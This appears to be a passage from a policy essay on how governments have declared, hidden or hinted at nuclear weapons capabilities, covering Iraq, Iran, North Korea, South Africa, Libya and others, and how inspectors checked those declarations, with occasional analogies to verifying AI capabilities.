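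Suppose a law ended chip exports to any country with an AI system that could break into defended networks without human help. A developer in such a country could require a person to approve one trivial step, then truthfully report that the system needed human help. If the exporting government's own companies depended on the sales, it would have little reason to test whether the approval made any difference.

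### What the laws may have prevented

The best case for the penalties is their deterrent effect. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) argues that since the late 1970s the threat of American sanctions has kept governments from starting weapons programmes, especially governments that depend on the United States. Those that go ahead tend to be insulated from American pressure, so sanctions usually fail once imposed, even if the threat of them works. The article supports this with statistics for 1950 to 2000 and with studies of South Korea and Taiwan. It also finds that sanctions have not halted programmes already under way, which fits Pakistan well.

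American policy may have had some effect even in Pakistan. *Keeping the bombs in the basement* (Rabinowitz and Miller, 2015) finds that after the United States failed to stop the nuclear programmes of Israel, South Africa and Pakistan, it still sought deals to prevent tests, public declarations, weapon-building or transfers of nuclear material. Officials in the 1980s also believed that export controls could delay Pakistan's programme, and Pakistan did not test until 1998.

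The threat of losing aid probably contributed to that restraint, but it is hard to say how much. Pakistan had reportedly received significant Chinese help with weapon design by 1982, so it had less need to test whether its bomb would work. When India tested, Pakistan followed within three weeks, even though further penalties were certain. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Could anything be done to stop them* concludes that no single action could have diverted Pakistan from the bomb, but leaves open whether steady pressure of several kinds might have.

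These successes have a drawback for anyone who wants truthful declarations. A deal that discourages a state from testing or announcing a weapon may calm its neighbours, but it also rewards the state for keeping quiet. Penalties are more useful if they fall early, before a government has a capability to hide, and if the government can escape them by changing course. CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019) stresses the second condition, because a government that expects punishment whatever it does has little reason to hold back. Such a government would also have little reason to be candid.

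## Iraq and Iran: hinting at a capability to deter attack

Pakistan's leaders tried to look further from a bomb than they were, because American law penalized countries for getting close to one. A government that fears invasion more than sanctions may want to look closer to a bomb than it is, or at least to make sure its enemies notice how close it has come. Iraq before 2003 is the standard example of a state that let others overestimate its weapons capability, though historians now dispute whether Saddam Hussein did so deliberately. Iran had less need to exaggerate, because it developed much of what it would need to build a weapon while inspectors watched, and at least one prominent former official then drew attention to this.

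### What Saddam believed his weapons had done

After the 2003 invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group, headed by Charles Duelfer, searched Iraq for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and found no stockpiles. In *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004), part of the Duelfer report, the group explained why Saddam had still behaved as though he had something to hide. It relied on captured files and on interviews with Saddam and his ministers in custody.

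Saddam thought his chemical weapons and missiles had saved him several times. He credited the chemical weapons with stopping Iranian ground offensives in the war of 1980 to 1988, and missile strikes on Tehran with breaking Iran's will to go on. He also believed that fear of his arsenal had kept the American-led coalition from advancing on Baghdad in 1991. The coalition had other reasons to stop, since its stated aim was to free Kuwait, but Saddam's belief shaped Iraqi policy whether or not he was right.

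By the mid-1990s Iraq had essentially no militarily significant stocks left, but its leaders still regarded Iran as their main enemy. In January 2003, as American troops gathered in Kuwait, the defence ministry held a conference of 200 senior officers, which concluded that Iranian weapons were a looming menace. Iraq's spies had collected nothing in 2001 that contradicted Iran's claim that its reactors were peaceful, but the Iraqis still assumed that Iran was seeking a bomb.

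Saddam therefore wanted the United Nations and Iran to believe different things. The UN would lift its economic sanctions only if it accepted that Iraq had disarmed. According to the Survey Group, Iran would be more cautious if it suspected that Iraq had not disarmed. Saddam thought the UN's inconclusive findings made Iran hesitate, and he feared that a thorough inspection would expose his weakness. He compared such an inspection to a warrior's blow to the wrist, which can disable a strong arm. He could not tell the UN and Iran different things, because both would read the same inspection reports.

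### What his own ministers believed

Saddam also left his generals unsure whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Until December 2002 he told them to do their jobs and leave the rest to him, because he had "something in his hand". He then told them that Iraq had no such weapons, and morale fell sharply, according to Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister. Just before the war he created doubt again by telling ministers to resist for a week, after which he would take over. Some took this to mean a secret weapon, though he may have been thinking of an insurgency.

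Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, the minister who ran Iraq's arms industry, was as well placed as anyone to know whether Iraq had hidden weapons. In the autumn of 2002 he heard Saddam ask what inspectors could discover "when we have nothing". Huwaysh still began to wonder whether Saddam had hidden something, because he could not see why President George W. Bush would be so sure without irrefutable evidence. After the war, senior Iraqis told American investigators that they had thought hidden weapons possible, which helped persuade the investigators that Saddam had been bluffing.

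### Was it a bluff?

The evidence that Saddam deliberately bluffed is weaker than the idea's fame suggests. Even the Survey Group's witnesses reported that he never discussed deception as a policy or talked openly about bluffing. *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood* (Helfont, 2023) traces the idea largely to Saddam's interrogation by George Piro, an FBI agent. After weeks of questioning, Saddam let slip that he feared an Iranian invasion, and Piro took this fear as the explanation for a bluff. An Iraqi general supplied the phrase "deterrence by doubt", but later withdrew it and said that Western news reports had influenced him.

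Historians have since worked through millions of pages of captured Iraqi records and, Helfont reports, have found no trace of such a strategy. In a closed meeting in the late 1990s, Saddam told his colleagues that Iraq had no hidden weapons, "not even one screw". This is hard to reconcile with what the generals said, and Helfont suspects some of them were trying to excuse their own conduct.

Pauly (2025), in *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a chapter of *The Art of Coercion*, offers a different explanation, based partly on Saddam's recordings of his own meetings. A threat can make a government give something up only if the government believes that complying will end the punishment. Saddam did not believe it would. In August 1991 he complained to advisers that he had given the Americans everything and received "not even a piece of bread". His government expected any new confession to bring more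 punishment, so it tended to admit what it thought its opponents already knew and hide the rest.

American policy left Saddam Hussein little to gain from a full and truthful declaration. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. The next year Congress made his removal national policy.

*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes Iraq as trapped, because both further revelations and continued denial made the lifting of sanctions unlikely. Some Iraqi officials made this worse because they feared that a new disclosure would anger Saddam even when he had authorised it. The scholar Gregory Koblentz points to the Special Security Organization, which had hidden weapons after the 1991 war and also protected Saddam from coups. Inspectors wanted to investigate it to learn how it had hidden the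 weapons. American intelligence had penetrated the inspection teams and was working to overthrow Saddam, so he had a strong reason to refuse them access even if he had no weapons to hide.

The critics, who doubt that Saddam planned a campaign of bluff, have the better case because recordings made at the time are stronger evidence than prisoners' recollections. But Saddam shared his thinking with few people, so he could have had a private motive that the archive does not record. He may have found Iran's uncertainty convenient without doing much to create it.

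### How a true denial failed

Iraq told the world for a decade that it had no banned weapons, and in the later years this was true. It struggled to prove this because in 1991 it had secretly destroyed most of its undeclared weapons, along with records that could have shown the destruction. A government that deleted a dangerous AI system and its test results would have a similar problem, since outsiders cannot examine a system that no longer exists.

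Iraq's reputation for concealment made its disclosures less credible. After Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who had run the weapons programmes, defected in 1995, Iraq released much more information. Western analysts took this as proof that Iraq was good at hiding things and confessed only when caught. The CIA later judged that it had been a genuine attempt to come clean.

Iraq's routine secrecy then looked like concealment. Before inspectors arrived, security officers hid papers about Saddam's family, prisoners and human rights abuses. The army moved its equipment around to protect it from cruise missiles, and Aziz said nobody on the responsible committee imagined this would look suspicious. In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, played the UN an intercepted order to clean out a site. Iraqi records later showed that officials had been worried about chemical traces from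 a programme that had ended long before.

Between November 2002 and March 2003, the UN's chemical, biological and missile inspectors carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites without finding the suspected arsenal. Anyone already convinced that Saddam was skilled at hiding weapons could attribute this to concealment. Political scientists writing on the blog Duck of Minerva argue that Washington invaded mainly to stop the nuclear programme it suspected. Historians still disagree about how sincere that suspicion was. If it was the main motive, the United States attacked Iraq for being close to a bomb when Iraq was not.

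### Iran's declared purpose

Iran has always described its nuclear programme as peaceful. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that the government was building two undeclared facilities, an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Inspectors went to Natanz in February 2003, and by the end of that year the IAEA had reported that Iran had worked on enrichment for 18 years without telling the agency. American intelligence later concluded that Iran had also run a nuclear weapons programme and halted it in the autumn of 2003, though Iran has never admitted to having one.

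Up to this point Iran had behaved rather like Pakistan, hiding what it could and denying the rest. It resumed enrichment in 2006 and increasingly enriched uranium in the open. In a 2015 agreement with six powers, Iran promised never to seek nuclear weapons. It agreed that for 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep a stock of no more than 300 kg, and it shut down most of its centrifuges. In return the other governments lifted many sanctions. The limits were meant to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for one bomb.

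President Trump left the agreement in 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits in 2019. In April 2021, days after sabotage at Natanz that it blamed on Israel, Iran started enriching uranium to 60 per cent and announced the new level, although it could have responded by rebuilding in secret.

### The uses of being nearly there

According to Levite and Dalton, Iranian officials seem to have debated how much to reveal to make the weapons option credible enough that others would leave the programme alone. Salehi's comparison with car parts in February 2024 fits that aim. He also said Iran had passed "all the thresholds of nuclear science and security". Salehi no longer ran the atomic energy organisation, so the government could benefit from the remark without taking responsibility for it.

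A state in this position can threaten to build a bomb if attacked, or bargain for rewards in return for stopping where it is. Levite and Dalton also describe a more aggressive use, in which a state attacks its enemies on a small scale and relies on its nuclear option to deter a large response. They think Iran's conduct shows that a state may be tempted to try this without a finished weapon.

For all these uses, Iran had to persuade its enemies both that it could build a bomb quickly and that it would not do so if they held back. Its repeated promises and the supreme leader's religious ruling against nuclear weapons supported the second claim. An enemy that discounted the promises would see only a threat, and every improvement in Iran's capability would give that enemy another reason to strike first.

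### Inspectors as witnesses

Salehi lost nothing by hinting, and a sceptic could have dismissed the hint as boasting. The IAEA's reports were much harder to dismiss, because its inspectors measured Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent and reported the total to member governments every few months. Iran's rivals therefore learned from a neutral body that the material existed.

Levite and Dalton warn that a threshold state can use the agency in this way to document its progress. As with Japan's plutonium, inspectors can verify the material but not what the state will do with it. The state can therefore gain an independent record of how close it is to a bomb, and some support for its claim that it reached that point lawfully.

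Iran is only a partial example. The reports also recorded its failures to cooperate, which included not declaring some material and removing monitoring equipment. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, warned that no other country without nuclear weapons was enriching uranium to such levels. Iran's opponents also used the figures, as when Marco Rubio cited enrichment to 60 per cent as proof that Iran was essentially a threshold state.

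Inspectors gave Iran outside confirmation of its nuclear capability, which Saddam never had because nobody could verify whether he was hiding weapons. Safety reports on AI could have a similar side effect. If independent testers publicly confirm that a country's best system can break into defended networks, they warn the public and also show rival governments that the threat is real.

### Two rounds of attack

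In 2012 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drew a red line at the UN that Levite and Dalton place at 20 per cent enrichment. Iran went far past it, but Israel did not bomb the enrichment plants for another four years. It attacked on 13 June 2025, apparently after concluding that Iran was moving beyond the threshold towards a weapon. American intelligence had told Congress in March that Iran was not building one. The United States nonetheless joined the attack on 22 June, and the two countries destroyed or badly damaged Iran's main enrichment plants within 12 days of Israel's first strikes.

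In February 2026 the United States and Israel began a broader war on Iran. Neither being close to a bomb nor holding back from building one had protected Iran.

Inspectors have not returned to any of the sites bombed in June 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan to the agency in 2025 but has never let inspectors in. The IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, as The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant* reported in November 2026. Iran's declaration gave its enemies reason to worry about the plant, and without inspections the IAEA cannot confirm what is there.

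Iran may be withholding access to protect any remaining sites rather than to hint at a capability. It has just lost its declared plants to bombing, which gives it an obvious reason not to reveal the location of any others. In November it told the UN nuclear agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of attack, though it reaffirmed its commitment to resume inspections when conditions allow (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026)). The United States, Britain, France and Germany have demanded that Iran restore access because nobody has verified its enriched uranium since the strikes, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026).

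Iran also continues to defend its right to enrich. On 6 December its mission in Vienna argued that neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor any other binding instrument limits enrichment to 3 per cent, according to *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to enrichment* (2026), from the state broadcaster Press TV. The mission is right that the treaty sets no ceiling. Western governments hold that UN resolutions restored in September 2025 require Iran to stop all enrichment, but Iran regards those resolutions as void.

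### Does nearness invite attack?

Governments could conclude from Iran that coming close to a bomb is dangerous. Other cases give this some support. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and the 2003 invasion of Iraq suggests that suspicion alone can be enough to provoke an attack.

Japan has been within reach of a bomb for decades without being attacked, so nearness provokes an attack only when combined with hostility. The timing of Israel's attack on Iran also depended on opportunity. By June 2025 Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally, and had destroyed much of Iran's air defence. If those defences had still worked, Iran might have kept its enrichment plants for longer, even with the same stock of uranium.

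An attack may also fail to stop a state from pursuing the bomb. Pauly recounts how Saddam responded to the 1981 bombing by putting more resources into nuclear work, hiding it better and avoiding foreign suppliers who might attract notice. Israeli intelligence began to hear of the secret enrichment programme in 1989. So a state that fears being attacked for appearing close to a bomb may hide the work instead of stopping it, and will then have even less reason to declare it.

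### Does only a finished weapon protect?

The opposite lesson is that Iran stopped too soon. Levite and Dalton think its leaders could reasonably conclude this if they compare Iran with North Korea, which has nuclear weapons and has not been invaded. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, and rebels with NATO air support overthrew its government in 2011. Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory in the 1990s, and Russia later invaded.

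These cases are weaker evidence than they seem. Libya was far from having a bomb, and Ukraine never had independent control of the weapons it gave up. Iran is the only threshold state to be attacked recently, and we cannot tell from one case what would have happened if it had gone further. Nuclear weapons also do not prevent every attack. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, and Iran struck it with missiles in 2025 and 2026. A bomb may still protect a government from invasion or overthrow, which is probably what Iran's leaders care about most.

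A state at the threshold could also be attacked while it was building a weapon. Levite and Dalton observe that governments usually reject using force to stop a state from reaching the threshold, but are more willing to consider it to stop the state from going beyond. Iran would be in the most danger during the months it spent trying to finish a weapon, especially now that its enemies have shown they will strike. Its officials say they intend to keep what they have gained and go no further.

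### North Korea claims a bomb before testing one

North Korea dealt with the problem by announcing that it had a weapon. It had expelled inspectors at the end of 2002 and declared in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A year later its scientists showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, what they said was plutonium metal. Hecker accepted that they could probably make the metal but saw no proof that they could turn it into a bomb. On 10 February 2005 the foreign ministry announced that North Korea had made nuclear weapons to defend itself against the Bush administration.

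No outsider could check North Korea's 2005 announcement. The country had plutonium, so the claim was plausible, but it did not test a nuclear device until October 2006. The yield was well below what its scientists had predicted to China. The announcement may have been true, or it may have described a device that nobody was sure would work. Either way, it gave North Korea something to bargain with, and in September 2005 the country agreed in principle to give up its weapons in return for security assurances and economic help.

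The announcement itself probably did not keep North Korea safe, since the United States had large forces tied down in Iraq and North Korean artillery could already shell Seoul. But it did North Korea much less harm than the same words would have done Iran. North Korea had already renounced the treaty and had few benefits left to lose. Iran still belonged to it, so by claiming to have built a bomb, Iran would have admitted breaking the treaty. Salehi could avoid that admission by talking about gearboxes and letting his listeners infer that Iran was able to build one.

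## How nuclear declarations were checked, and which proved false

Nobody outside North Korea could check its 2005 announcement that it had a bomb. In 1992 it had declared only about 100 grams of plutonium, and within months inspectors had evidence that its account was false. Several other governments made formal nuclear declarations between the 1980s and 2004. Some told the truth and others lied. Iraq lied at first and later told broadly the truth, but it did not persuade its main opponents.

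### North Korea's hundred grams

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not bring its inspection agreement into force until April 1992, nearly five years late. According to *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997), the IAEA had officially known of only a small research reactor and a related test assembly before North Korea submitted its first report that May. The report listed a larger working reactor, two bigger ones under construction and a "radiochemical laboratory", which was really a reprocessing plant. North Korea said it had separated plutonium there once, in 1990, from a few damaged fuel rods. The amount it declared was about an eightieth of a significant quantity.

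Inspectors wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which technicians handle plutonium, and sent the smears to laboratories in Europe and the United States. Reactor plutonium contains some plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so freshly separated plutonium contains almost none. After *t* years, the ratio of americium-241 atoms to the remaining plutonium-241 atoms is roughly 2^(*t*/14.3) − 1. There are about 5 americium-241 atoms per 100 plutonium-241 atoms after one year, 10 after two and 16 after three. Analysts can measure this ratio to calculate when somebody separated the plutonium.

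*North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) explains that the samples pointed to separate campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991. If North Korea had run the plant only once, they should all have given the same date. The share of plutonium-240, which rises the longer fuel stays in a reactor, also differed between the waste and the finished plutonium, so the two had not come from the same fuel. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, compared them to two gloves that didn't fit, according to former inspectors interviewed for *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards* by PNNL, an American government laboratory.

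North Korea replied that waste from a 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste. Albright reports that some officials thought its explanations might account for a few of the discrepancies, but not the glove-box measurements. So there is strong evidence that North Korea lied about the number of campaigns, but only weak evidence of how much plutonium was involved. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) could say only that the undeclared plutonium might amount to "grams or kilograms". Albright put the total at possibly 6 to 13 kg, but warned that such estimates may be too high because no analyst wants to guess too low.

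North Korea had allowed the smears voluntarily. The inspectors think it did not know how much the smears could reveal, since the agency had only just gained access to the technique through its work in Iraq. The next government to hide plutonium would already know this.

Testing more waste might have settled the quantity. American satellite photographs showed two probable waste sites that North Korea had disguised. It had covered one with soil and landscaping. At the other, workers had piled earth around the lower floor of a two-storey building, so inspectors who visited in September 1992 saw only one storey. North Korea called both sites military and refused further access. When the IAEA demanded a special inspection, which goes beyond the places a state has declared, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. In April 1993 the agency's board found it in breach.

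A year later its operators unloaded the reactor so quickly that inspectors could not record where each fuel rod had been, which destroyed the best remaining evidence of how much plutonium it had made. The United States then negotiated a freeze on the programme in return for fuel oil and two modern reactors. The deal postponed a full check of the 1992 declaration by at least five years. Fischer writes that the United States was willing to accept uncertainty about past production to stop North Korea making more plutonium. The total was still uncertain in June 2008, when North Korea declared 30.8 kg and outsiders had expected about 40, according to NTI's *North Korea Declares 31 Kilograms of Plutonium*.

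### South Africa's two declarations

South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, and in October it gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material and facilities. The list included the highly enriched uranium that engineers had already removed from six bombs and melted down, but it did not mention the bombs.

The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reports the inspectors' first findings. They found no evidence that the list was incomplete. They had visited Vastrap, the abandoned test site in the Kalahari, where their hosts showed them a metal shed and said the air force used it for storage and as a workshop. Stumpf (1995), who ran South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation, explained that workers had built the shed over one of the test shafts. He argued that South Africa had no duty to reveal the bombs, because the treaty looks forward from the day a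 state joins. On that view, a declaration could be correct and complete and still omit a nuclear arsenal, provided the state had dismantled it before joining.

The inspectors still had to find out whether South Africa had made more highly enriched uranium than it declared. They began by comparing the amount of uranium-235 that went into enrichment with the amount that came out. Apart from losses and whatever stays in the equipment, all the uranium-235 that enters an enrichment plant must leave in the enriched product or the depleted waste. If the outputs fall short, somebody may have hidden some of the product.

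South Africa's uranium balance did not add up at first, but careless measurement of depleted uranium, a waste the plant's managers had considered almost worthless, could explain the gap. For 300 tonnes of depleted uranium, an error of one-hundredth of a percentage point in the uranium-235 content amounts to 30 kg of uranium-235, more than a significant quantity. PPNN's *South Africa's Nuclear Deterrent Programme and Non-Proliferation Policy* (1993), a summary of a workshop presentation, says that South Africa had more than 600 cylinders of this waste. Each needed two weeks of mixing before anyone could sample it properly, so treating them one after another would have taken 23 years.

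The team therefore also estimated how much the plant could have produced. The operators had records of electricity use, shutdowns, and which parts of the plant were running that went back to the mid-1970s, although the rules required only five years' worth. Inspectors reconstructed 15 years of operation with hand calculators, and specialists in several countries dated samples of the paper and ink, according to the PNNL interviews. A forger would have had to invent thousands of records that agreed with one another. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) concluded that the plant's capacity was consistent with the declared amount. An AI developer's training and testing logs might support a similar reconstruction, if the developer keeps them and an inspector can show that they are genuine.

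On 24 March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told parliament about South Africa's nuclear bombs. In the speech (de Klerk (1993), *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session*), he complained that allegations of hidden uranium were becoming a campaign and harming the country's nuclear industry. CIA analysts wrote the next day that scrutiny had "probably forced de Klerk's hand", though they judged the announcement a good-faith effort. Demetrius Perricos, who led the inspectors, later said that they would have had to raise the subject if de Klerk had not, because South Africa had far more highly enriched uranium than its research reactor needed.

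The government had finished destroying the programme's secret documents the day before the speech. But it had kept the uranium accounts, some damaged components and the logbooks showing how workers had built each weapon. Inspectors matched the numbers on the parts to the logbooks and traced the bomb uranium back to the civilian stock. They also watched workers fill the test shafts with sand and concrete.

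Some of the programme's history remained less certain than its uranium inventory. De Klerk said that South Africa had never acquired nuclear weapons materials from abroad, but the IAEA recorded that the Atomic Energy Corporation had received tritium in 1977, and later accounts trace it to Israel. Tritium can increase a bomb's yield, but South Africa eventually used this supply to make luminous light sources. Accounts also differ on when the work became a weapons programme. De Klerk gave the date as 1974 in his speech, while Stumpf put it at about 1977.

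### Iraq's "full, final and complete" declarations

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its banned weapons programmes and gave inspectors unusually wide powers to check. Iraq's first nuclear declarations left out the sites it had built for its secret weapons programme. It denied any work on a weapon until October 1991, when it admitted during the seventh inspection that it had done research on one, according to a history compiled by the Federation of American Scientists.

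Iraq made the largest revision to its nuclear declarations in August 1995, after Hussein Kamil defected. It gave the IAEA hundreds of thousands of pages and said Kamil had ordered officials to withhold the information, according to a report circulated by the United Nations (1995). Iraq also disclosed a crash programme, begun after it invaded Kuwait, to make a bomb from reactor fuel under IAEA safeguards.

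Iraq submitted a draft "Full, Final and Complete Declaration" of its nuclear programme in March 1996 and the final text in September, then kept adding annexes. The IAEA eventually found no significant discrepancy between this account and its own understanding of the programme. It cautioned that some uncertainty is inevitable when inspectors try to prove the absence of things that are easy to hide.

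Iraq's account of its biological weapons was much less accurate. In October 1997 the UN commission responsible for checking it called it incomplete and significantly inaccurate, as the Acronym Institute reported at the time. A government can therefore be broadly truthful about one programme while misleading inspectors about another, which makes its truthful account harder to believe. Iraq submitted another declaration in December 2002, but the United States did not accept it and invaded three months later.

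### Libya and South Korea come forward

Libya announced in December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. It had been negotiating secretly with Britain and the United States since March. In October those governments had arranged the seizure of a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya from the smuggling network run by A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist. The network had also given Libya documents on how to make a warhead.

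Inspectors arrived within days of the announcement, and American aircraft removed the most sensitive equipment and papers in January 2004. The IAEA's board found that Libya had broken its safeguards agreement, but praised its cooperation and reported the breach to the Security Council for information only. The United States lifted most of its sanctions that year. By 2008 the agency had no outstanding questions about the nuclear programme. Libya was less honest in declaring its chemical weapons. After rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, the new government declared a hidden stock of mustard gas and shells.

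South Korea's case involved much smaller quantities. In August 2004 the country told the IAEA that government scientists had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000 without declaring it. They had produced about 0.2 grams, enriched to 10 per cent on average and up to 77 per cent. This contained less than a millionth of a significant quantity of uranium-235. South Korea also acknowledged that scientists had separated less than a gram of plutonium in the early 1980s.

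The Additional Protocol had come into force for South Korea that February, so the government had to declare more and inspectors could visit more places. The agency had already found traces of plutonium in samples from the 1990s and had asked to see the laser laboratories. Its board expressed serious concern but did not formally find South Korea in non-compliance. Critics contrasted this leniency with the board's treatment of Iran.

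### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil had both built secret enrichment plants outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and each suspected the other of wanting a bomb. In November 1983 Argentina announced that it could enrich uranium, after notifying Brazil's president by letter. In July 1987 Brazil's president toured the Argentine plant. Brazil also gave Argentina advance notice before announcing that September that it could enrich uranium too, and Argentina's president visited the Brazilian plant the following year.

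In 1991 Argentina and Brazil set up a joint agency, ABACC, to keep accounts of nuclear material in both countries. ABACC sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. Each country has good reason to inspect its neighbour closely, and its engineers know the technology. But the two countries could also agree to overlook something, so the IAEA inspects both as well.

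The arrangement has not removed every dispute. In 2004 Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors fully see its centrifuges, saying it needed to protect the design. Brazil and the agency agreed that inspectors could check the uranium while much of the machinery stayed hidden. ABACC began after Argentina and Brazil had largely lost interest in a bomb, so it is better evidence that mutual inspection can preserve trust than that it can create trust between determined rivals.

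### What the truthful declarations had in common

| Declaration | Why then | Was it true? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina and Brazil, 1983–1987: secret enrichment | To reassure each other | Yes, as far as is known | Visits, then joint inspections |
| South Africa, 1991: material and facilities | It had joined the treaty | Yes, but silent about past bombs | Two years of checks |
| Iraq, 1991–2002: banned programmes | Security Council orders, then a defection | False at first; nuclear account later broadly true | Sanctions, then invasion |
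| North Korea, 1992: 100 grams of plutonium | An overdue treaty obligation | No | Finding of breach, crisis, then a deal |
| South Africa, 1993: six dismantled bombs | Growing suspicion | Yes, in its main points | Broad acceptance |
| Libya, 2003: nuclear and chemical programmes | Talks on sanctions and a seized ship | Nuclear yes; chemical incomplete | Most sanctions lifted |
| South Korea, 2004: past experiments | Wider inspection rules | Yes, as far as is known | Criticism without a formal finding |

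Most of the governments that told the truth had already decided to stop. South Africa had dismantled its bombs, Libya had agreed to hand over its equipment, and South Korea said its experiments were over. They also let inspectors in and faced few consequences for what they admitted. The decision to stop usually had other causes. Van Wyk and Möser (2019) attribute South Africa's decision to domestic and regional changes, with some influence from events in Eastern Europe.

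Iraq had stopped too, but its early lies and the American commitment to removing Saddam Hussein left it with little credibility and little to gain. Even in South Africa, Stumpf complained of unnecessary foreign pressure during the inspections and thought that in other circumstances the pressure could have derailed them.

These governments' disclosures were less spontaneous than the pattern suggests. De Klerk faced growing suspicion, a shipment to Libya had been seized, and South Korea had just given inspectors wider access. Fear of discovery may explain their candour just as well as the decision to stop does, and a government confident of keeping its secret might have kept quiet.

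Argentina is the most useful exception for AI, because it revealed a capability it meant to keep. Its announcement surprised American intelligence, so the plant does not seem to have been close to discovery. But Argentina had broken no treaty by building the plant and was not admitting to a weapon.

### What inspectors can conclude

IAEA inspectors examined weapons work in Iraq because the Security Council empowered them to, and in South Africa because the government invited them. Without such a mandate or invitation, as Levite and Dalton point out, the agency can report missing material or a refusal of access, but cannot directly attest that a state has a weapons programme, let alone how far it has progressed. The agency's head can add context in a personal capacity, as Rafael Grossi has done on Iran.

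This is why Levite and Dalton want analysts to add compatibility, cohesion and consistency to the tests of correctness and completeness. Their method starts from everything a weapon requires and works backwards to see which parts a state has and which are missing. The earlier cases show what each test could add:

- **Compatibility:** South Africa's stock of highly enriched uranium was too large to be explained by the needs of one research reactor.
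- **Cohesion:** That uranium and the deep shafts in the desert together suggested a route to a weapon.
- **Consistency:** A civilian operator has little reason to bury a waste store and landscape the ground above it, as North Korea apparently did.

The tests depend on the analysts' judgement, and a suspicious analyst can fit innocent facts into a pattern. Before the 2003 invasion, the CIA decided that aluminium tubes ordered by Iraq were for centrifuges. IAEA experts compared the tubes with Iraq's rockets and correctly concluded that they were for rockets. Both the CIA and the IAEA were in effect testing compatibility. The extra tests are therefore useful for deciding where to look next, but are a poor basis for declaring a government guilty.

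### The lies nobody found

All these cases are known because somebody found the evidence or chose to reveal it. A government that lied successfully would appear honest in the record, as Iraq did until 1991. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, note that the safeguards system had largely missed Iraq's secret programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the country lost the Gulf War. Gaddafi's hidden chemical weapons became known only after he fell from power.

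Large lies are probably rare, because enrichment and reprocessing plants are hard to hide for decades and employ many people who might talk. Small lies are easier to hide, and South Korea left its plutonium experiment undeclared for more than twenty years. Allison and Herzog add that the final work on a weapon can take place in small laboratories, where outsiders have little to observe.

The record also leaves out many honest declarations. Dozens of governments report their nuclear material every year and inspectors find nothing wrong, but nobody writes case studies about these reports. The share of false entries in the table therefore cannot show how often governments lie about their nuclear programmes.

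## Why states reveal or withhold what they can do

A government usually knows more about its own weapons than its rivals do, so the rivals have to act on guesses. Political scientists call this advantage private information. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, explains why governments often cannot share it honestly, even when both sides would gain. By contrast, economists studying salesmen had earlier concluded that everyone discloses everything under certain conditions. Those conditions rarely hold between states, which helps explain the secrecy in the nuclear cases.

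### Why a bare statement teaches little

Suppose two states dispute something worth $100, and a war over it would cost each of them $20. If both think the odds are even, each expects $30 from fighting, which is half of $100 minus the $20 cost. Both would then do better with any split that gives each more than $30. But if each is certain of winning, each expects $80 from fighting, and no split of $100 can give both that much.

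They could avoid the second situation by comparing notes on their forces, but each also wants a bigger share of the $100. A weak state may exaggerate its strength to deter an attack or win concessions, while a strong one may hide its strength to keep its rival from preparing. Fearon shows that when a state loses nothing by making a statement, it has reason to say whatever brings it the best treatment. The listener therefore learns nothing and ignores the statement, unless the two states deal with each other often enough for reputation to matter.

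A signal is informative if it requires effort or risk that a weaker or less determined state would not accept. Mobilising troops can be informative, as can a public promise that would ruin a leader who broke it. North Korea's announcement in 2005 that it had a bomb was far less informative than its test in 2006, because a state without a working device could have made the announcement but could not have conducted the test.

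Sometimes a state cannot reveal a military advantage without losing it. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost sure they could beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff gave Japan even odds if it attacked at once. If the Russians had known what he knew, they might have conceded more over Korea and Manchuria. But they had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its army, and Fearon points out that revealing the plan of attack could have ruined it.

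### Why silence can give a seller away

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) considers a salesman who can hide facts about a product but cannot falsify them. Sanford Grossman reached essentially the same result around the same time.

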